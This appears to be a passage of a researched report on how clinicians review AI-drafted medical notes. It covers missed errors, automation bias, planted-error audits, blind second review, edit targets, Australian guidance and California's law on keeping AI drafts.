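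Missed findings deserve particular attention in future trials. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which raters identified missed findings in 18.5% of their evaluations of AI reports and 17.8% of those of radiologists' reports. The AI did almost as well as the radiologists, but a reviewer would still often have to notice something missing from the draft.

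A reader who has the image may still not search it, as the mammography study reported by AuntMinnie showed for cancers that the AI had missed. The researchers suggest setting the AI's threshold to reduce false negatives. An AI scribe could similarly include more symptoms and possible diagnoses, but the draft would be longer and have more false leads.

Measuring agreement and confidence is a poor substitute for planting errors in drafts. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) studied both, along with mental demand, in a test of AI-drafted text in which seven radiologists interpreted 50 abdominal CT cases. Agreement and confidence could improve because the draft was good, or because readers followed it whether or not it was right.

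### How much clinicians say they check

Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2026 and published the results in October. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. Most used ChatGPT, usually for letters and discharge summaries.

These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two-thirds (64.3%) had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Only about one in five of all participants knew of any guidance on generative AI from their institution.

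Users who trusted the AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). Those who had found a serious error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for other users. This may be because finding an error makes people more careful, but people who check more are also more likely to find errors. So people who rarely check may keep trusting the AI because they never see its mistakes.

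Users' average trust in the AI's accuracy was only 44.4 out of 100, and some may have skimmed passages they had good reason to think were safe. But 70% probably overstates how thoroughly they checked, because people tend to exaggerate how conscientious they are, and doctors in other studies were poor judges of their own reviewing. A reviewer can also read every line and miss the error, as many of the doctors around Baltimore did. The survey covers one hospital and mostly a consumer chatbot, so the figure may not apply to scribes built into a record system.

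### Planting errors in routine work

A hospital could directly measure how often reviewers miss errors under ordinary time pressure by having the software put a known mistake in a small share of real drafts. When the clinician tries to sign, the software would record whether the mistake was still there, then reveal it and restore the correct text. The hospital could also change the order of the problems to test for framing effects, or remove a symptom to test for the effects of omission.

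Few companies that sell AI scribes give hospitals systematic evidence on how clinicians detect errors in drafts, according to *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, by Biro, Pines and colleagues. Two of the five authors work for Suki, a scribe company. The paper recommends local tests, including simulations, which carry no risk to patients but can't fully reproduce the pressures of a clinic.

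Planted errors would measure a whole clinic's performance much more precisely than one doctor's. If a doctor signs 4,400 drafts a year and one in 200 contains a planted error, the doctor is tested 22 times. A doctor who catches 11 of those errors could have a true detection rate from about 30% to 70%. Fifty such doctors would provide 1,100 tests, enough to estimate their average detection rate to within about three percentage points.

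The main danger is that a planted error could reach the record through a software fault, or affect a decision before the clinician signs. Planting no dangerous errors would limit this risk, but the hospital would learn less about whether reviewers catch the errors that matter most. Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Staff who see the tests as a trap may stop cooperating, so the hospital should tell them in advance that it runs them.

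### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another clinician writes an assessment from the recording or transcript of a visit without seeing the draft or the signed note. The hospital then compares the draft, the signed note and the assessment. This can detect a questionable diagnosis or emphasis even when every fact in the note is correct.

If the second clinician disagreed with the first, that wouldn't prove the draft had steered the first, who saw the patient and may have noticed things that nobody mentioned aloud. The hospital could test this better by giving some doctors, chosen at random, drafts with blank assessments. If these doctors agreed with the blind reviewers' diagnoses more often than doctors with full drafts did, the drafted assessments would be a likely cause of the difference.

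Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose auditing scribe transcripts, though to check whether care follows guidelines. They would select visits at random within each level of clinical risk and automatically include certain serious situations. If reviewers disagreed, another independent reviewer would examine the case. Reviewers could also answer "insufficient information", because a transcript contains only reasoning spoken aloud. Misrai and colleagues warn that auditors who see an AI's flags first may anchor on them, which would recreate the problem the audit is meant to detect.

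A second review takes a lot of time and still misses some errors. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in major Chinese hospitals already review more than 100 reports a day on average, and that even experienced ones miss up to 10% of subtle but consequential errors. Reviewing a small random sample would take less time and give an estimate of how often errors occur, but it would leave most of them uncorrected.

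An AI can review every case. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that checked 25,104 chest X-rays after radiologists had signed their reports. The checks uncovered clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1% of them, or about 25 patients. Because the checks came after the signature, they couldn't influence the radiologist's first judgment. This safeguard would be weaker if the same model wrote and checked the draft, since it could easily make the same mistake twice.

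### Why a target for edits backfires

Tracking unedited notes, as the UC Davis researchers recommend, costs almost nothing. A clinician who signs every draft unchanged for a month deserves a closer look. But if the hospital tells its staff how much to edit, the number of unedited notes will stop being a useful measure.

Suppose doctors must change at least 5% of the words in each draft. In a 200-word draft, a doctor can meet the target by replacing "reports" with "states" and making nine similar substitutions, without checking any facts. A doctor who reads carefully and corrects one wrong drug name has changed only 0.5% of the words and fails. Doctors in Taipei could use similar substitutions to get past the hospital's filter for copied text.

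Even sincere editing can change many words but little meaning, as it did in the New York study of hospital summaries. Good drafts also need fewer changes, so a fixed target for edits would lead to more pointless ones as the software improved. The Seoul discharge notes suggest that editing can even make a good draft slightly worse.

A hospital can avoid these incentives by using unedited notes only to decide which doctors' reviewing to check. If a doctor leaves many drafts unchanged but catches planted errors, the hospital has no reason to demand more editing.

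### What Australian guidance asks of clinicians

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) for ambient scribes lists automation bias as a risk. It leaves responsibility for the record with the clinician, who should check the draft for invented content, missing information, over-summarisation and bias, ideally as soon as the visit ends.

The Commission's companion *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises clinicians to investigate further when the AI's output contradicts their intuition. That advice works only if the draft hasn't already influenced their intuition, and the guide doesn't require them to form one before reading the draft.

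Both documents ask clinicians to label AI-assisted records, report incidents and discuss the tool's performance with colleagues. Neither sets out a test of whether reviewers catch errors, so much of the monitoring depends on what reviewers happen to notice. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* quotes a document from the country's health department that says, "Quality assurance relies on clinicians reviewing scribe outputs".

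The guidance may have more effect on what the software drafts. According to the Commission, a scribe that adds recommended tests or treatments to its summary is subject to regulation as a medical device. One that suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned to the patient may also need to be registered. This gives companies a reason to leave new clinical judgments out of drafts, although a scribe could still turn a doctor's spoken "maybe" into a firm diagnosis.

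### Keeping the first draft

California has gone further with police reports, which some departments use AI to draft from the audio of officers' body cameras. SB 524, which became law on 10 October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), requires departments to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the official report.

Section 13663 of the California Penal Code also requires the report to disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must record who used the AI and which footage it used. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported the law, argues that keeping the draft makes it easier to see which parts of the final report came from the AI.

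The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill, cites a health worker's testimony that AI had described a patient with HIV as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. If that statement appeared in a signed note and the draft no longer existed, nobody could tell whether the software or the doctor had drawn the conclusion.

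If the hospital keeps the drafts, it can count how many of the software's errors remain after review. Suppose, as an invented example, that auditors compare 400 drafts with the recordings and find 40 errors, 14 of which remain in the signed notes. The doctors missed 35% of the software's errors. If the auditors had only the recordings and signed notes, they couldn't tell those 14 errors from ones the doctors had introduced, and they wouldn't know about the 26 the doctors had corrected.

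Stored drafts don't show what the doctor would have concluded without one, so they are better for measuring missed errors than changed decisions. But they make experiments on steering much easier. A hospital could randomly vary which of two reasonable diagnoses a draft lists first, then check whether the signed notes and the doctors' orders favor the diagnosis listed first. Without stored drafts, it would have no reliable record of what each doctor saw.

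### Cost, privacy and liability

The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police organisation, objected that keeping drafts and audit trails would add costs for storage, training and staff time. The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, replied that one widely used program already had the necessary features and that departments would only need to change its settings.

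Storing the text should be cheap for hospitals too. The 104 million notes written at the University of Pennsylvania's health system over six years would take up about a terabyte at 10,000 characters each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Secure systems and backups cost more, but most of the expense would come from paying clinicians to compare drafts with their sources.

Privacy is a stronger objection, particularly to keeping recordings and transcripts. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that recordings and transcripts capture remarks a doctor would normally leave out of the record, and details about relatives and friends who never agreed to be recorded. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* weighs the value of preserving patients' own words against the security risks and the legal duty to limit stored data.

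Keeping a draft is less intrusive than keeping a recording because a draft usually contains much less information. But auditors need the source to tell whether a draft was wrong. Misrai and colleagues suggest keeping the audio briefly with restricted access, then deleting it and using transcripts with patients' identities masked. A hospital could keep every draft and audit a random sample before the audio is deleted.

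Doctors also worry that lawyers will use any difference between the recording, the draft and the note against them. In *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry reports on an August 2026 ruling by a Washington state trial court. A patient had asked for the recording of her telehealth visit. The court decided that the recording served an administrative purpose and that state medical records law didn't entitle her to it. The ruling concerned a patient's request for records, so it doesn't settle whether lawyers could obtain recordings or drafts in a malpractice case.

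The American Medical Association and two Washington groups argued in that case that only the final note reflects the doctor's professional judgment. The distinction between draft and final note is clear when a doctor rewrites the draft, but much less clear when the doctor signs it unchanged. Steering is a question of how much of the judgment in the final note came from the draft, and destroying the draft removes the best evidence for answering it.

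Still, keeping drafts could distort review if doctors fear what the drafts will show. A doctor who deletes a far-fetched "possible cancer" from a draft creates evidence that a patient's lawyer could use if cancer later appears. Leaving the phrase in might feel safer, even if it leads to needless tests. California's law addresses part of this problem for the police by specifying that a draft is not the officer's statement. For medicine, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* recommends storing the AI system's records separately from the medical record. Misrai and colleagues would also keep audits meant for learning separate from discipline. These measures might make doctors edit more freely, but separate storage doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the hospital to hand over a draft.
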